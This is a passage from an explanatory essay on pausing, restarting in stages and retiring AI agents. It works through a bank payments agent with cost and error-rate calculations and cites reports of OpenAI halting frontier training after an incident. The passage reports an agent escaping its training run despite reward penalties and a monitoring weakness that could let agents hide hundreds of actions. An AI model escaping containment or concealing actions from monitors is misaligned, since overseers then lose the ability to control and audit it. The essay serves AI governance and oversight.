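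OpenAI also cut that training off from the live internet. In the bank's terms, this bounds the fault, because an agent with no connection can't reach an outside chatbot, regardless of why it tries. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

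OpenAI chose these conditions, judged itself whether it had met them and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI's attacks on its own systems were a serious test and may well have made the restart safe. But outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before the restart, whereas the FAA could question Boeing's.

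OpenAI has since moved towards a more formal process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This process resembles the bank's risk department and has the same weakness, since everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to proceed.

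### A staged return

Before the agent makes any payment, the bank has to reconcile its records with the clerks'. During the stop, two clerks paid 60 urgent invoices an hour by hand. If they worked for two hours and the payment system still lists those 120 invoices as unpaid, the agent will pay them again at a cost of 60,000 euros, twice what the original fault cost in an hour.

The agent can then return in stages, which Perez calls a structured reopening. Anthropic's withdrawn models returned this way between 26 June and 1 July 2026.

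| Share of traffic | Payments an hour | Error-free payments needed | Time | Upper limit on error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 300 | 10 hours | 1% |
| 25% | 150 | 1,500 | 10 hours | 0.2% |
| 100% | 600 | None; the normal alarms apply | | |

The limits come from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of payments made without an error, so 300 such payments give a limit of 1%. At 5% of traffic, the system handles 30 payments an hour, which one clerk can check at two minutes each. If the bank holds each payment until she has checked it, an error costs nothing. Checking every payment at the next stage takes five clerks.

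The first hour would almost certainly expose the original fault, because if 10% of payments were still wrong, the chance of 30 correct ones in a row would be about 4%. The remaining nine hours are for finding smaller faults. Even a 1% error rate would mean six wrong payments and 3,000 euros an hour at full traffic.

The two stages hold back 95% of the agent's payments for ten hours and 75% for another ten, which costs about 12,750 euros at the usual 750 euros an hour. A repeat of the original fault at full traffic would cost only about 6,200 euros, because the alarms and the switch would end it within about 12 minutes. The stages are therefore worthwhile mainly for faults that the alarms would miss. For example, a 1% error rate wouldn't normally set off an alarm that allows 5 unmatched payments in 100, but it would cost 120,000 euros over a 40-hour week. By that comparison, the stages pay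 for themselves if such a fault is at least 11% likely.

If engineers have found and removed a simple cause, the bank could skip the 5% stage. With the system handling 25% of traffic, five clerks can check 300 payments in two hours.

The payments in each stage must be a random sample. If the head of payments picks long-standing suppliers whose details never change, 300 correct payments provide no evidence about the group in which the fault occurred. A mid-month run without errors also doesn't rule out a fault that appears only at month-end.

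If a clerk finds a wrong payment, the bank should halt the stage and look for the cause. If the old fault caused the error, the agent goes back to the restart criteria. If the error is minor and unrelated, the stage can continue, but the bank needs about 474 payments instead of 300 to reach the same 1% limit, which takes nearly six more hours.

### Permanent retirement

Some systems shouldn't be restarted after a stop. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site 千龙网, reports that OpenAI will not restart the training run behind the September incident, in which the agent escaped even though the run's reward system already penalised such escapes. OpenAI plans a new run with additional measures to keep the model within its task.

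The bank can compare the cost of the payments agent's errors with the cost of replacing it with clerks. Suppose a clerk costs 30 euros an hour, so the 20 clerks needed to replace the agent cost 600. An error rate of 0.2% at full traffic also costs 600 euros an hour. Above that rate the clerks are cheaper, even before counting the cost of running the agent, although this ignores the clerks' own mistakes and the share of misdirected money the bank would recover. An agent that has passed only the 5% stage could therefore still be worse than no agent, which is another reason for the 25% stage.

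Even when keeping the agent makes financial sense, the bank should retire it if engineers can neither find the cause nor bound it, or if the agent could do irreversible harm that no limit on its permissions would prevent.

If a stopped agent hasn't met its restart criteria within 90 days, senior managers should either pay for a further repair or retire it. Without a deadline, the agent may stay switched off for a year while its program, vendor account and perhaps a forgotten credential remain in place for somebody to misuse. Retirement means deleting the agent's accounts, ending the vendor's access and keeping the logs for as long as a supplier could bring a claim.
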